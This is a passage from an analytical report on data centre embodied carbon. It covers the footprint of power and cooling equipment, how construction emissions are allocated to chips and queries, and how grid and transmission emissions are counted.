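Engineers call the power, cooling, ventilation and plumbing systems of a building its services. In a data centre they make up much of the construction footprint, and an estimate that stops at concrete and structural steel misses them completely. The two fullest inventories divide up as follows, in tonnes per megawatt:

| | Lin and colleagues | Data4 |
|---|---|---|
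| Building | 275 | 502 |
| Power supply and backup | 606 | 381 |
| Cooling and ventilation | 625 | 187 |
| Racks, raised floor, network cabling and other items | 324 | no separate line |
| Transport and site work | no separate line | 248 |
| Total | 1,829 | 1,318 |

Lin and colleagues found that low-voltage switchgear and its wiring had the largest footprint of the power equipment, at 212 tonnes. The equipment that carries power through the hall to the racks added 130 tonnes, uninterruptible power supplies 107, transformers 73, generators 51 and lead-acid batteries 35. They left out medium-voltage switchgear because the grid operator typically owns it at a site of this size. A large AI campus may well own that switchgear, along with a substation.

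Generators add less carbon than their weight suggests because they are mostly plain metal, while switchgear and power supplies contain a lot of copper and electronics.

The two inventories disagree most on cooling. The chillers alone come to 318 tonnes per megawatt in the model and 59 at Marcoussis. The sites differ in cooling design and spare capacity, but a fivefold gap probably also reflects the product data. Lin and colleagues used manufacturers' declarations where available, and otherwise similar models or suppliers' lists of materials. Data4 combined declarations with technical data sheets and a generic database. Until more manufacturers publish comparable declarations, analysts can't tell which chiller figure is more accurate.

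The hypothetical site is also an ordinary corporate data centre, with racks that draw 6 kilowatts each. Network cabling, raised floors and racks make up 85% of the 324 tonnes for other items. Their total falls as racks become denser, dropping by 41% when power per rack rises from 6 to 10 kilowatts. AI racks draw far more than 10 kilowatts, so this part of the estimate is probably too high for an AI hall. But the model leaves out liquid cooling loops to the chips, and AI servers need more network cable per rack than ordinary ones.

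Refrigerant leaks add to a data centre's footprint, but construction totals leave them out because they belong to the use stage. Lin and colleagues assume that chillers leak 0.5% of their refrigerant a year, equivalent to about 4 tonnes of CO2. This implies that the full charge is equivalent to about 800 tonnes, nearly three times the footprint of the building. The chillers use R-134a, a common refrigerant with a strong warming effect. Data4 assumes a leak rate six times as high, at 3% a year, but chose refrigerants that cause less warming per kilogram.

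### How large is the share of services?

Estimates of the services' share vary, partly because they are percentages of different totals. HVAC&R News' *The true carbon cost of data centres* cites a 2026 report by MECLA, an Australian alliance for reducing emissions from building materials. The report puts services at up to 60% of a data centre's upfront embodied carbon, compared with around 14% in most buildings, and at up to 90% over the data centre's whole life, including repairs and replacements. *Circular thinking for data centres*, by the engineering firm Arup, gives a maximum of 88%.

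These are all upper limits, and real projects can fall well below them. At Marcoussis, services account for 53% of the emissions from producing materials and equipment. In the model by Lin and colleagues, power and cooling make up 67% of the total, or 85% once racks, cabling and the other items are included.

In the Texas assessment, by contrast, concrete and steel account for 70 to 85% of construction emissions. That share might be right for the building alone, but it cannot be right for a complete data centre with an inventory similar to the one for Marcoussis, where the foundations and frame together cause 43% of production emissions.

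EUDCA, whose paper Arup's staff helped to write, found that many assessments exclude mechanical and electrical services, even though Arup's own assessments had shown them to be a huge component. This can leave out more than half of a data centre's embodied carbon, though it makes some sense for an office block, where services account for little of the total and few manufacturers publish data. EUDCA recommends reporting results both per square metre and per megawatt, which would at least make it easier to notice when a study has an unusually heavy building or omits the equipment.

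Some operators have begun to track construction emissions relative to a data centre's size. AirTrunk divides emissions from construction and fit-out by IT capacity. The result is about 1.3 tonnes per kilowatt for Marcoussis and 1.8 for the Schneider Electric model. Other developers use emissions per square metre of data hall, which they can lower by spreading the same equipment over a larger floor.

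Measuring only carbon also leaves out some of the material burden. The power supply system at Marcoussis causes 17% of the carbon emissions from production but more than 60% of the depletion of minerals and metals, mostly because of the copper in cables, transformers and switchboards. Replacing a concrete frame would do almost nothing to reduce this depletion.

### How much cement will the American build-out need?

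RMI, an American energy research group, expects data centre expansion in the United States to require 2 million tonnes of cement through 2030. Using traditional concrete would produce 1.9 million tonnes of CO2, Energy Connects reported in *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions*. This is about as much as 415,000 petrol cars emit in a year.

RMI's estimate of 1.9 million tonnes is hard to reconcile with ICEF's reference facility. At that facility's 615 tonnes of concrete emissions per megawatt, the estimate would cover only about 3 gigawatts of data centres. Even at the 233 tonnes per megawatt in the Schneider Electric model, it would cover about 8 gigawatts. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that global data centre demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171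 and 219 in 2030. The American share of that growth should be several times larger than 8 gigawatts.

If the expansion were 40 gigawatts, RMI's total would come to 48 tonnes of concrete emissions per megawatt, less than half the lowest figure in the Texas assessment. Either RMI counted only part of the expansion, or its cement estimate is too low, or the published inventories overstate the amount of concrete. The first two seem more likely, since even the real building at Marcoussis needed over 1,000 cubic metres of concrete per megawatt.

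### What timber and low-carbon concrete save

Cement causes most of concrete's emissions, so builders can cut them by using less concrete or by replacing some of the cement, often with slag from blast furnaces. Data4 does both, using low-carbon concrete in foundations and prefabricated hollow slabs that halve the amount of concrete it needs. The company credits these changes with a 13% cut in carbon per megawatt built since 2022, and aims for a 38% cut by 2030.

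Concrete may not account for all of the 13% saving, because Data4's *Demonstrating the full environmental impact of data centers through life cycle analysis* attributes the same percentage to "various measures" over six years. The modest size of the saving is still believable. If the building causes less than half of production emissions, and some of that comes from steel, even halving the concrete can't reduce the total by much.

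New concrete mixes also have to be strong enough, and testing them is slow. *Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers* (2022) describes a machine learning model that combines data on past concrete recipes and their strength with environmental data on the ingredients. The team tried the model's results at a data centre under construction in DeKalb, Illinois.

Timber can replace part of the frame. *Embodied carbon*, by the data centre operator Equinix, describes a project with timber columns and beams under a concrete deck. This design cut emissions from producing the materials by around 15% compared with a traditional concrete frame. The lighter structure also needed smaller foundations. Counting the carbon stored in the wood raises the saving to about 33%, but that carbon returns to the air if the timber eventually rots or is burned.

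If Equinix's 15% saving applies only to the building, the saving for a whole data centre would be about 2% with the proportions in the Schneider Electric model and 7% with those at Marcoussis. Reusing an old building saves more carbon. Lin and colleagues cite Serverfarm's estimate that modernising an existing data centre saves 88% of the embodied carbon of a new one. If that figure also applies only to the building, the saving is 13% of Lin and colleagues' total.

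Larger savings therefore have to come from the cooling and power equipment. Operators can install fewer spare chillers and generators, add power supplies only as the halls fill up, and choose equipment by its declared carbon footprint. They have to plan for this early. Alexi Barnstone, who wrote the MECLA report, warns that the first decisions about cooling, backup power and redundancy fix a site's carbon for decades, and that developers often make them before anyone has calculated the emissions.

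## How is a building charged to a chip, a model or a query, and why do the shares differ so much?

To divide a data centre's construction emissions among the things it does, an analyst has to choose an amortisation period and an allocation rule, neither of which can be measured. These two choices, along with the carbon intensity of the electricity, largely explain why Google puts construction below 2% of some chips' emissions while other sources put "embodied carbon" as high as 69% of a data centre's total. The figures also differ because the 69% originally referred to something else.

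### From tonnes to grams per kilowatt-hour

To add construction to an energy-based estimate, an analyst divides it by all the electricity the servers will use during the amortisation period:

Construction per kWh = construction emissions ÷ (average IT load × 8,760 hours × years)

The 1-megawatt site that Lin and colleagues modelled has 1,829 tonnes of embodied emissions in its building, power and cooling equipment. At full load, its servers would use 175,200 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so each kilowatt-hour of IT energy would carry about 10 grams. Lin and colleagues assumed that the site runs at half load, which doubles the figure to 21 grams. Other periods give these results:

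| Amortisation period | Full load (g per kWh of IT energy) | Half load (g per kWh of IT energy) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 14 | 28 |
| 20 years | 10 | 21 |
| 60 years | 3.5 | 7 |

Lin and colleagues assume a typical data centre life of 15 years, and Google uses 20. The bottom row uses 60 years, a common study period for ordinary buildings, but this is misleading for a data centre. Lin and colleagues give the building shell 50 years, the chillers 20 and the lead-acid batteries only four, so dividing the original 1,829 tonnes by 60 leaves out several rounds of replacements.

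A better method spreads each part's emissions over its own service life. With the lifetimes in the model, this comes to about 98 tonnes a year, or 11 grams per kilowatt-hour at full load and 22 at half load. The simple 20-year method gives a similar result here, 91 tonnes a year, mainly because the shell's long life roughly offsets the short lives of the batteries and power supplies.

Adding up everything the operator installs within 20 years gives a higher figure, which Lin and colleagues put at 2,400 tonnes, or 120 tonnes a year. This assigns slightly too much to the users of those 20 years, because some of the replacement equipment still has years of use left when the period ends.

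### Who pays for the empty half?

Suppose two tenants share this site and have to divide 91 tonnes a year. Each has reserved 500 kilowatts. One runs AI servers that draw 400 kilowatts on average and take up a fifth of the floor. The other runs ordinary servers that draw 100 kilowatts and take up the rest.

| Allocation rule | AI tenant (tonnes a year) | Other tenant (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
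| Energy used | 73 | 18 |
| Reserved power | 46 | 46 |
| Floor area | 18 | 73 |

The AI tenant's share varies fourfold depending only on the basis used to allocate the building. Energy is the easiest basis because operators already meter it. Reserved power better reflects how much equipment is needed, since the operator has to install enough transformers and chillers for the power a tenant might draw. Floor area makes sense for the shell, but the shell is only 15% of the total in this model. An analyst could allocate the shell by floor area and everything else by reserved power, which would give the AI tenant 42 tonnes and the other tenant 50.

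The rules also treat unused space differently. Under the energy rule, if the second tenant leaves, the AI tenant is charged all 91 tonnes because it uses all the energy. If the analyst instead charges for reserved power as a share of the site's capacity, the AI tenant is still charged 46 tonnes, and the other half is assigned to nobody unless the operator reports it.

Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede use a capacity rule of this kind to divide the 1-megawatt model's emissions among servers by power draw. In a half-empty hall, the servers would therefore be charged for only about half the building's emissions. They charge each server's share of construction at the start and add a smaller amount each year for maintenance and replacement. They also correct for PUE. The megawatt in Lin and colleagues' model is already IT capacity, so if this correction means multiplying each server's draw by PUE,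 it charges the servers too much.

### Google's assessment of five chips

Schneider and colleagues assessed five versions of Google's TPU that went into service between 2020 and 2024. Three are general-purpose, with eight chips to a host computer. The other two, v4 and v5p, are larger chips for training big models, with four to a host. The functional unit is one complete AI computer over six years, but Schneider and colleagues report most results per chip, dividing the computer's total by the number of chips in it.

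The team assessed the hardware using parts lists and suppliers' data, and took machines apart where there were gaps. They estimated the chips' emissions with a simulated chip factory from the research centre imec. To measure electricity use, they took readings from the power supplies of machines across Google's fleet every five minutes and added 4% for conversion losses. They then scaled a representative month's use to six years and multiplied it by a PUE of 1.10.

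The team used a much rougher method for construction, taken from Google's carbon reports for cloud customers. It starts with a single estimate of construction emissions for all the company's data centres, including their power and cooling systems, and assigns a twentieth of that total to each year. It then divides each year's share among all Google's machines in proportion to their energy use.

The table shows the results per chip, including the chip's share of the host. The last column shows construction emissions divided by the electricity the chip accounts for over six years, including cooling and power losses.

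| Chip | Average power (W) | Making and shipping hardware (kg) | Construction (kg) | Electricity, location-based (kg) | Construction (g per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 148 | 327 | 59 | 3,137 | 6.9 |
| v5e | 146 | 344 | 59 | 3,104 | 7.0 |
| v6e | 272 | 583 | 109 | 5,759 | 6.9 |
| v4 | 292 | 576 | 117 | 6,187 | 6.9 |
| v5p | 544 | 884 | 218 | 11,532 | 6.9 |

For the v5p, 544 watts × 1.10 × 52,560 hours is about 31,500 kilowatt-hours. Dividing 218 kilograms by this gives 6.9 grams per kilowatt-hour. The other chips give the same result apart from rounding, as they must under this allocation rule. The table's five figures for construction emissions are therefore a single estimate multiplied by five amounts of electricity.

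Construction has therefore become another multiplier on energy, with the same limitations as PUE. If Google built its next data centre with half the concrete, the rule would spread the saving across every machine in the fleet rather than credit it to the chips in that building. A half-empty hall would likewise raise the rate slightly for every machine. Idle machines still draw about 60% of their average power, so one left idle all year would be charged only about 60% of the usual construction share, even though it takes up as much of the building.

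Google's rate is also lower than the 1-megawatt model's. Seven grams per kilowatt-hour of total electricity equals 7.6 grams per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, while the model gives 10 grams at full load and 21 at half load. If Google's halls ran at 70% of capacity on average, its rate would correspond to about 930 tonnes per megawatt of capacity, roughly half the model's figure. Large sites may well need less material per megawatt, but Google's inventory might also be less complete.

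### From the chip to a model or a query

At 7 grams per kilowatt-hour, the building emissions charged to a job depend on how much electricity the job uses. Google's median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, so it is charged about 0.0017 grams, equal to roughly 5% of the emissions that Google published for the prompt.

Schneider and colleagues use GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as their example for training. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. They estimate that doing this on v4 chips would cause 107 tonnes of emissions under market-based accounting, including 25 tonnes of embodied emissions. Construction accounts for 17% of a v4 chip's embodied emissions, so the building's share is about 4 tonnes.

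More efficient chips reduce this share without any change to the buildings. The v5e uses 2.16 kilowatt-hours for 10¹⁸ operations and the v6e uses 0.86, so construction emissions for that amount of computing fall from 15 grams to 6. This is reasonable, since the same hall delivers more computing, but it means that a falling figure is not evidence of better construction.

The study also follows two real training jobs, but it seems to leave the building out of their emissions. In one of them, a fine-tuning job on v5e machines, each training step took 5.67 seconds. Schneider and colleagues multiplied this time by the machine's embodied emissions rate and got 0.082 grams per step, all of it from making and shipping the hardware.

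Charging the building to the job by time, as was done for the hardware, would add 0.014 grams per step. Charging it by energy would add 0.021, because this job draws 1,728 watts per machine against a fleet average of 1,171. An analyst who charged buildings to chips by energy and chips to jobs by time would therefore get a different answer from one who used energy for both. The difference hardly matters here, where the total is 0.418 grams per step, but it would matter more on a cleaner grid.

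### How the electricity changes the share

Construction emissions per chip stay fixed, while emissions from electricity vary more than tenfold with the grid and the accounting method. The table shows this for the v6e, using Google's figure of 109 kilograms for construction and, for comparison, the 298 kilograms that follow from the half-loaded 1-megawatt model.

| Electricity accounting | Electricity over six years (kg) | Construction share, Google's figure | Construction share, half-loaded model |
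|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, 2023 | 5,759 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Hourly matching, 2023 | 3,305 | 2.7% | 7% |
| Market-based, 2023 | 2,141 | 3.8% | 10% |
| Hypothetical 90% carbon-free power, hourly matching | 509 | 9% | 21% |

The hourly method counts carbon-free electricity only when it is available in the same hour and region as the demand. Schneider and colleagues based the last case on regions where more than 90% of Google's electricity is already carbon-free by this stricter standard.

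The conclusion that construction is under 5% of lifetime emissions holds for the first three rows but not the fourth. With the half-loaded model's figure, it holds only for the first. Emissions from hardware manufacturing limit how far construction's share can rise. Even if electricity caused no emissions, construction would make up 16% of the v6e's total with Google's figure and 34% with the half-loaded model's.

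Schneider and colleagues estimate that running the chip factories on 90% carbon-free power would cut manufacturing emissions by 47%. If construction emissions stayed the same, construction's share in the last row would rise further, from 9% to 11 or 12%.

### An assessment that starts from the model

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) starts from one language model, Mistral Large 2, rather than from hardware as Google did. The French company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. Training the model and running it for 18 months, up to January 2025, caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. A 400-token reply, about a page of text, caused emissions of 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres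 of water. These figures use location-based accounting and include server manufacturing.

According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, electricity was the main source of emissions, while making graphics chips, processors and data centres accounted for a "significant share". That share combines the building with the hardware inside it. Google's results suggest that the hardware accounts for much more of it than the building, since making and shipping the hardware causes four to six times the emissions of construction for every chip studied. Mistral's hardware figures are approximate because nobody had published a reliable inventory for graphics chips.

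Mistral AI calls its figure for the emissions of a reply "marginal", but the figure includes a share of servers that already exist, so it is attributional, like Google's.

An assessment also has to spread, or amortise, the emissions from training a model over its replies. If training caused 10,000 tonnes of emissions and the model gave 10 billion replies before its retirement, each reply would carry 1 gram, including a small share of the emissions from constructing the building where the model was trained. With only 1 billion replies, each would carry 10 grams. For this reason, Mistral proposes that developers track the ratio of inference to total emissions, but would leave publishing it optional.

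The building's share of mineral depletion depends heavily on how analysts weight different metals. Mistral converts each metal to an equivalent amount of antimony, a scarce element. It counts a kilogram of gold as 2.35 kilograms of antimony and a kilogram of copper as only 0.000000161 kilograms, so 100 tonnes of copper cable count the same as about 7 grams of gold. Data4 found that power equipment dominated mineral depletion at its site near Paris, mainly because of its copper, and that result would be very hard to reproduce with Mistral's weights. Either Mistral's copper figure is a misprint or the two assessments use different scales, so their results for materials should not be compared until it is clear which.

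### Where "38 to 69%" comes from

*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (Jadhav, Nagaraju and Liu, 2026) gives a much higher range for embodied carbon, 38 to 69% of a facility's total over 60 years. It cites a 2024 case study from the iMasons Climate Accord, an industry group that works on data centre emissions.

The two numbers match the results of Lin and colleagues exactly, but there they describe scope 3 emissions, and the period is 20 years. These are the model's cumulative emissions in tonnes, for a half-loaded site on the average American grid:

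| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and refrigerant on site (scope 1) | 17 | 174 | 347 |
| Purchased electricity (scope 2) | 2,238 | 22,385 | 44,770 |
| Fuel extraction and line losses (scope 3) | 669 | 6,579 | 13,145 |
| IT equipment (scope 3) | 2,425 | 7,130 | 11,980 |
| Facility infrastructure (scope 3) | 1,829 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Travel and commuting (scope 3) | 74 | 233 | 412 |
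| Total | 7,252 | 38,401 | 73,054 |
| Scope 3 as a share of the total | 69% | 41% | 38% |
| Facility infrastructure as a share of the total | 25% | 5% | 3% |

The share falls from 69% after one year to 38% after 20, so the range reflects the length of time counted, not uncertainty about one quantity. After one year, the total includes all the emissions from the site's construction but only a year's worth from its electricity. The 69% therefore describes a data centre scrapped after one year, which is unrealistic.

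Scope 3 also includes a large amount of emissions that are not embodied in buildings or equipment. By year 20, its largest component is fuel extraction for power stations and losses on power lines. Without those and travel, embodied emissions fall from 59% of the total in year 1 to 20% in year 20, and most of that comes from servers. Facility infrastructure ends up at about 3%, close to Google's results.

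Most of the remaining difference is in the IT equipment, whose embodied emissions are 137 grams per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in the 1-megawatt model and 41 grams for the TPU v6e. Lin and colleagues assume ordinary servers that last four years and have 5 tonnes of embodied emissions per kilowatt. The v6e has about 2 tonnes per kilowatt of average power and lasts six years in Google's assessment.

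The range also leaves out some of the results the model can produce. On the French grid, scope 3 makes up 76% of cumulative emissions at year 15, and facility infrastructure about 10%. In Singapore, where electricity causes more emissions, the infrastructure's share is about 3%.

The iMasons figure almost certainly has the same origin. Supply Chain 360's *iMasons, Amazon, and Schneider Electric Push Data Center Emissions Transparency* attributes the 38 to 69% range to Schneider Electric, which employs Lin and colleagues, and correctly calls it scope 3. Data Center Frontier's *iMasons Climate Accord Unites Major Hyperscalers for Better Reporting* also uses the range for scope 3 in its account of the group's open letter, so the label changed to "embodied carbon" at some point between the letter and the 2026 paper.

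The origin of the 60-year figure is less clear. A separate assessment could have produced the same two numbers, but that would be quite a coincidence. The 1-megawatt model doesn't support the claim either. If it is extended to 60 years with the same grid and regular replacements, embodied emissions are about 19% and facility infrastructure is below 3%. A much cleaner grid would raise both shares, but then the claim should include that assumption.

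### Why company reports show more

Year 1 of the model resembles a company's greenhouse gas inventory, which counts construction emissions all at once. An LCA assigns that year only about a twentieth of the emissions from constructing the building and a sixth of those from making the hardware.

A growing company can therefore report several times the construction emissions that an LCA would assign to the same year. For a company with 20 halls like the one in the model, an LCA with 20-year amortisation charges 1,829 tonnes a year in total. If the company builds five more halls in one year, its inventory shows 9,145 tonnes for construction, while the LCA charge for all 25 is 2,286 tonnes. If it builds nothing the next year, the inventory shows zero for construction and the LCA charge stays at 2,286 tonnes. The two methods agree only when the company builds just enough to replace the halls that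 wear out.

Google's own figures show a smaller gap of this kind. Under market-based accounting, manufacturing makes up about 25% of the TPUs' lifetime emissions, while suppliers' hardware manufacturing makes up about 32% of the company's reported emissions for 2023. Schneider and colleagues consider the treatment of first-year purchases the largest cause. The company's report also covers activities unrelated to AI chips, such as making consumer devices.

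Both methods are valid. The inventory shows roughly how much a building boom adds to emissions now, which is more useful for a company with a 2030 emissions target. The LCA shows how much of the building a particular chip or query uses up, so it would be a mistake to apply the building's share of an inventory to a query.

### When does a more efficient building pay for itself?

Amortisation affects shares, but it doesn't change how much a decision saves. Jadhav and colleagues compared 611 ways of arranging the cooling loops of Frontier, an American supercomputer. Using two loops instead of the four that its builders installed would save about 50 tonnes over seven years, out of some 3,370, mainly because it needs less piping. Pipes last longer than seven years, so an analyst who spread them over 20 would credit the first seven with only about 18 tonnes. The builder would still have avoided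 all 50. (Four loops do have the advantage of less expected downtime.)

The same reasoning applies to replacing a whole building. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) gives a simple formula for the carbon saved each year by moving computers to a building with a lower PUE. The collaboration runs a particle physics experiment at CERN and uses about 100 computing sites around the world.

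Carbon saved per year = (PUE reduction ÷ old PUE) × annual electricity use of the old building × grid carbon intensity

Dividing the old building's electricity use by its PUE gives the IT energy, and multiplying this by the reduction in PUE gives the electricity saved. The payback time is the new building's construction emissions divided by the emissions saved each year. The collaboration works through two cases, each with an old site that draws 5 megawatts. Constructing the new building, which has 10,000 square metres, emits 500 kilograms per square metre, or 5,000 tonnes in total.

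| | France | California |
|---|---|---|
| PUE, old to new | 1.6 to 1.1 | 1.2 to 1.1 |
| Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 33 | 227 |
| Saving (tonnes a year) | 452 | 829 |
| Payback | about 11 years | about 6 years |

California's improvement is much smaller than France's, but it offsets the new plant's embodied emissions sooner because Californian electricity causes nearly seven times the emissions of French electricity. In France, the Californian improvement would take about 41 years to offset them, by which time most of the new plant would have worn out.

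The figure of 500 kilograms per square metre is for ordinary reinforced concrete buildings, so it probably leaves out most of the power and cooling equipment. The generous floor area partly makes up for this. At 1,829 tonnes per megawatt of IT load, offsetting the building's emissions would take about 13 years in France and nine in California. Those times would double if the new building had twice the capacity its servers needed.

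The original paybacks also rest on the favourable assumption that the grid's carbon intensity stays constant. If it fell by 5% a year, the paybacks would lengthen to about 16 years in France and seven in California. The ATLAS Collaboration concludes that a PUE reduction of even 0.1 is very likely worthwhile where electricity is carbon-intensive, and it expects grids to improve too slowly to change that conclusion.

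The formula rightly leaves out the emissions from constructing the old building, because no decision can undo them. It also applies only if the operator moves the existing computers. In the French case, the IT load is about 3.1 megawatts. Buying new servers for it at 5 tonnes per kilowatt would add more than 15,000 tonnes, three times the emissions of the new building. Savings from the lower PUE alone would then take about 45 years to offset the total, so the case for moving would depend on how much more efficient the new servers were.

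## Who is charged for new power plants, lines and substations?

The ATLAS Collaboration's payback formula multiplies the electricity saved by the grid's average carbon intensity, which is the total emissions of an area's power stations divided by the electricity they generate. Most life cycle assessments use the same average. It usually covers only emissions from burning fuel, so it leaves out line losses and the construction of power stations, lines and transformers. It also can't show whether a new data centre leads someone to build a power station or keep an old one open.

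### What the average leaves out

Schneider and colleagues exclude line losses and the upstream emissions of purchased electricity, such as those from building coal plants, because they consider them either small or outside an AI developer's control. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) exclude fuel supply and plant construction from their worldwide inventory of AI data centres.

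These omissions differ greatly in size. In the 1-megawatt model by Lin and colleagues, fuel extraction and line losses add 29% to the emissions from purchased electricity over 20 years. Building the power stations usually adds much less. The table combines emission factors from *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (Shao, Yu and Wong, 2025) with assumed levels of output.

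| Plant | Construction (tonnes per MW) | Assumed output and life | Construction (g/kWh) | Fuel burned (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 77 | 60% of capacity, 30 years | 0.5 | 635 |
| Gas | 69 | 60%, 30 years | 0.4 | 544 |
| Wind | 228 | 35%, 25 years | 3 | 0 |
| Solar | 674 | 20%, 25 years | 15 | 0 |

Building a megawatt of solar panels causes nearly ten times the emissions of building a megawatt of gas plant, but if the panels displace gas power, they make up for those emissions in about nine months. Leaving out plant construction makes little difference to an assessment when the grid emits 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, but leaving out 15 grams for solar construction would be a serious error on a very clean grid that emits 30 grams.

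### A share of the grid, or the change in the grid

Suppose a grid supplies 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year from clean plants that already run at full output and 50 TWh from gas plants that emit 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. It emits 25 million tonnes a year, an average of 167 grams per kilowatt-hour. New data centres then add 10 TWh of annual demand, and the gas plants supply all of it. Emissions rise by 5 million tonnes, and the average rises to 188 grams.

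An attributional assessment charges the data centres the new average, or 1.9 million tonnes. The other 3.1 million tonnes of the increase goes to existing customers, whose electricity now looks dirtier although they have changed nothing. A consequential assessment charges the data centres the full 5 million:

Consequential emissions = grid emissions with the new load − grid emissions without it

An advantage of the attributional method is that everyone's shares add up to the real total. If all customers on this grid calculated their emissions using the gas plants' figure of 500 grams, they would together report 80 million tonnes, but the power stations emitted 30 million. Others can also check the records behind the average. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), for example, uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's data on the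 generation and emissions of individual power plants.

The consequential method is better for deciding whether or where to build. A region with plentiful hydropower may have very low average emissions, but if its dams have no water to spare, the extra electricity for a new data centre will have to come from another source. However, nobody can observe how the grid would have run without the new load. It's also debatable whether the newest customer should be assigned the gas plants' emissions, since any existing customer could reduce the plants' output just as well by using less.

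The answer also depends on the time allowed. Short-run marginal emissions come from the existing plants that produce more when demand rises, usually the cheapest ones with capacity to spare. Over several years, companies build new plants and close old ones in response to demand, and the long-run effect includes these changes. With the factors in the table above, and Google's 2023 average for comparison, one extra kilowatt-hour could cause any of the following:

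| Method | What supplies the load | Emissions (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Existing mix of plants | 366 |
| Short-run marginal | An existing gas plant runs more | 544 |
| Long-run | New plants, 60% solar and 40% gas | 227 |
| Long-run | A coal plant stays open | 635 |

The coal figure is low, since many coal plants emit around 1,000 grams. The long-run result can be well below or well above the short-run one, so an analyst shouldn't use today's marginal plant to represent a data centre that will run for 20 years. The average is usually more practical for a query on an existing service, but the long-run change matters most for a new campus, even though it is the hardest to estimate.

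Plant construction creates another risk of double counting. Some life cycle databases already include construction in their grid factors, so adding a new solar farm separately would count part of that construction twice. An analyst also shouldn't add an average-based footprint to a consequential one, because both cover the same power stations.

### What a joint plan for PJM builds

Shao and colleagues modelled what might be built for data centres over 15 years in the region served by PJM, a grid in the eastern United States that supplies about a third of the country's data centres. For each year, the model selects sites and servers for data centres, adds solar, wind, gas, batteries and power lines, and retires coal plants. It then tests the plan hour by hour on four typical days a year, under 50 scenarios for demand and weather. It minimises costs plus a carbon price, which starts at $22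 per short ton.

The study gives the cumulative emissions from building power plants and batteries by 2040 in American short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tonnes.

| AI demand | Million short tons | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 203.6 | 185 |
| Baseline | 178.2 | 162 |
| Efficiency gains | 156.7 | 142 |
| Surges from new models | 143.8 | 130 |
| AI bust | 108.6 | 99 |

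Solar accounts for about 62% of these emissions. Even in the bust, the region has to replace retiring coal plants, supply growing demand from other users and meet state requirements for renewable energy. A consequential assessment would therefore attribute only the difference between the top and bottom rows, 95 million short tons (86 million tonnes), to the extra AI demand. An attributional assessment would divide the full 185 million among all users of the new plants. For comparison, the data centres and their servers cause 117 million tonnes of embodied emissions in the high-demand case.

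These results show what a well-coordinated region could do. Companies may act quite differently, because developers choose their own sites and power supplies. The model never adds gas plants, because they conflict with the carbon goals set for it, and it retires coal at the maximum rate of 3 gigawatts a year in all five cases. In a simpler one-year comparison, planning the grid and data centres together led to 5.6% lower operational emissions and 14.7% lower embodied emissions than planning them separately.

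When the study's model counted embodied as well as operational emissions, it installed 25.5% more renewable capacity, yet embodied emissions fell by 10.5%. This is puzzling because solar, wind and batteries all have higher construction emissions per unit of capacity than gas plants. A large shift from solar to wind, or to servers with lower embodied emissions, could explain the fall, but the comparison doesn't break it down. The result is therefore weak evidence that counting embodied carbon favours renewables.

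For transmission, Shao and colleagues report only investment. In the high-demand case, the region spends about $9.4 billion on lines in five steps, the largest being $3.2 billion in 2036. Applying the study's own cost and emission factors to this spending gives roughly 4 million tonnes of emissions, about 2% of those from building power plants and batteries. But the model treats each of PJM's 21 zones as a single point, so it leaves out the local lines and substations that connect a data centre to the grid.

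### A new line and substation, per kilowatt-hour

A hypothetical data centre draws 200 megawatts on average and needs a new 30-kilometre line and a substation, both rated at 300 megawatts. Over 40 years it uses 70 terawatt-hours.

Shao and colleagues estimate a power line's embodied emissions at 21,340 pounds (9.7 tonnes) per kilometre per megawatt. Lin and colleagues' figure for transformers, 73 tonnes per megawatt, can serve as a rough proxy for the substation.

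| Part | Calculation | Tonnes of CO2e | g/kWh of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 9.68 × 30 km × 300 MW | 87,100 | 1.2 |
| Substation | 73 × 300 MW | 21,900 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 109,000 | 1.6 |

The line factor is probably too high. At ICEF's emission factor for steel, it is equivalent to 1.5 tonnes of steel per metre of this line, far more than the towers and cables are likely to contain. If the true factor is a tenth as large, the total falls to about 0.4 grams per kilowatt-hour. The substation proxy could be too high because it comes from a small site with duplicate power supplies, or too low because it leaves out high-voltage switchgear and foundations. Some switchgear also contains sulphur hexafluoride, and a one-kilogram leak of this gas warms the climate about as much as 24 tonnes of CO2.

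Even the higher total is well below Google's 7 grams for data centre construction. It would rise to about 4 grams if the data centre closed after 15 years and nobody else used the connection, and to nearly 13 grams if the line were 300 kilometres long. Electricity losses probably add more emissions than building the connection. If 5% of the electricity were lost on the way, a grid that emits 366 grams per kilowatt-hour generated would emit another 19 grams for each kilowatt-hour delivered.

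This calculation assigns all of the connection's carbon to one customer, but many grid upgrades serve several. The payment rules for these upgrades are a poor guide to dividing the carbon because they differ between grid operators. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared nine operators and found that those in Texas, Denmark, France and Britain make data centres pay part of the cost of reinforcing the grid. Those in Ireland, Alberta and Tokyo do not, and PJM was still discussing it. If carbon were divided according to who pays, the same line would count towards a data centre's footprint in Denmark but not in Ireland.

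Reserved power is a better basis, because operators size lines for the highest demand they expect. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load if it could curtail 0.25% of demand at critical times. A data centre that agreed to cut its use at those times might not need a new line, even if it used almost as much electricity over the year.

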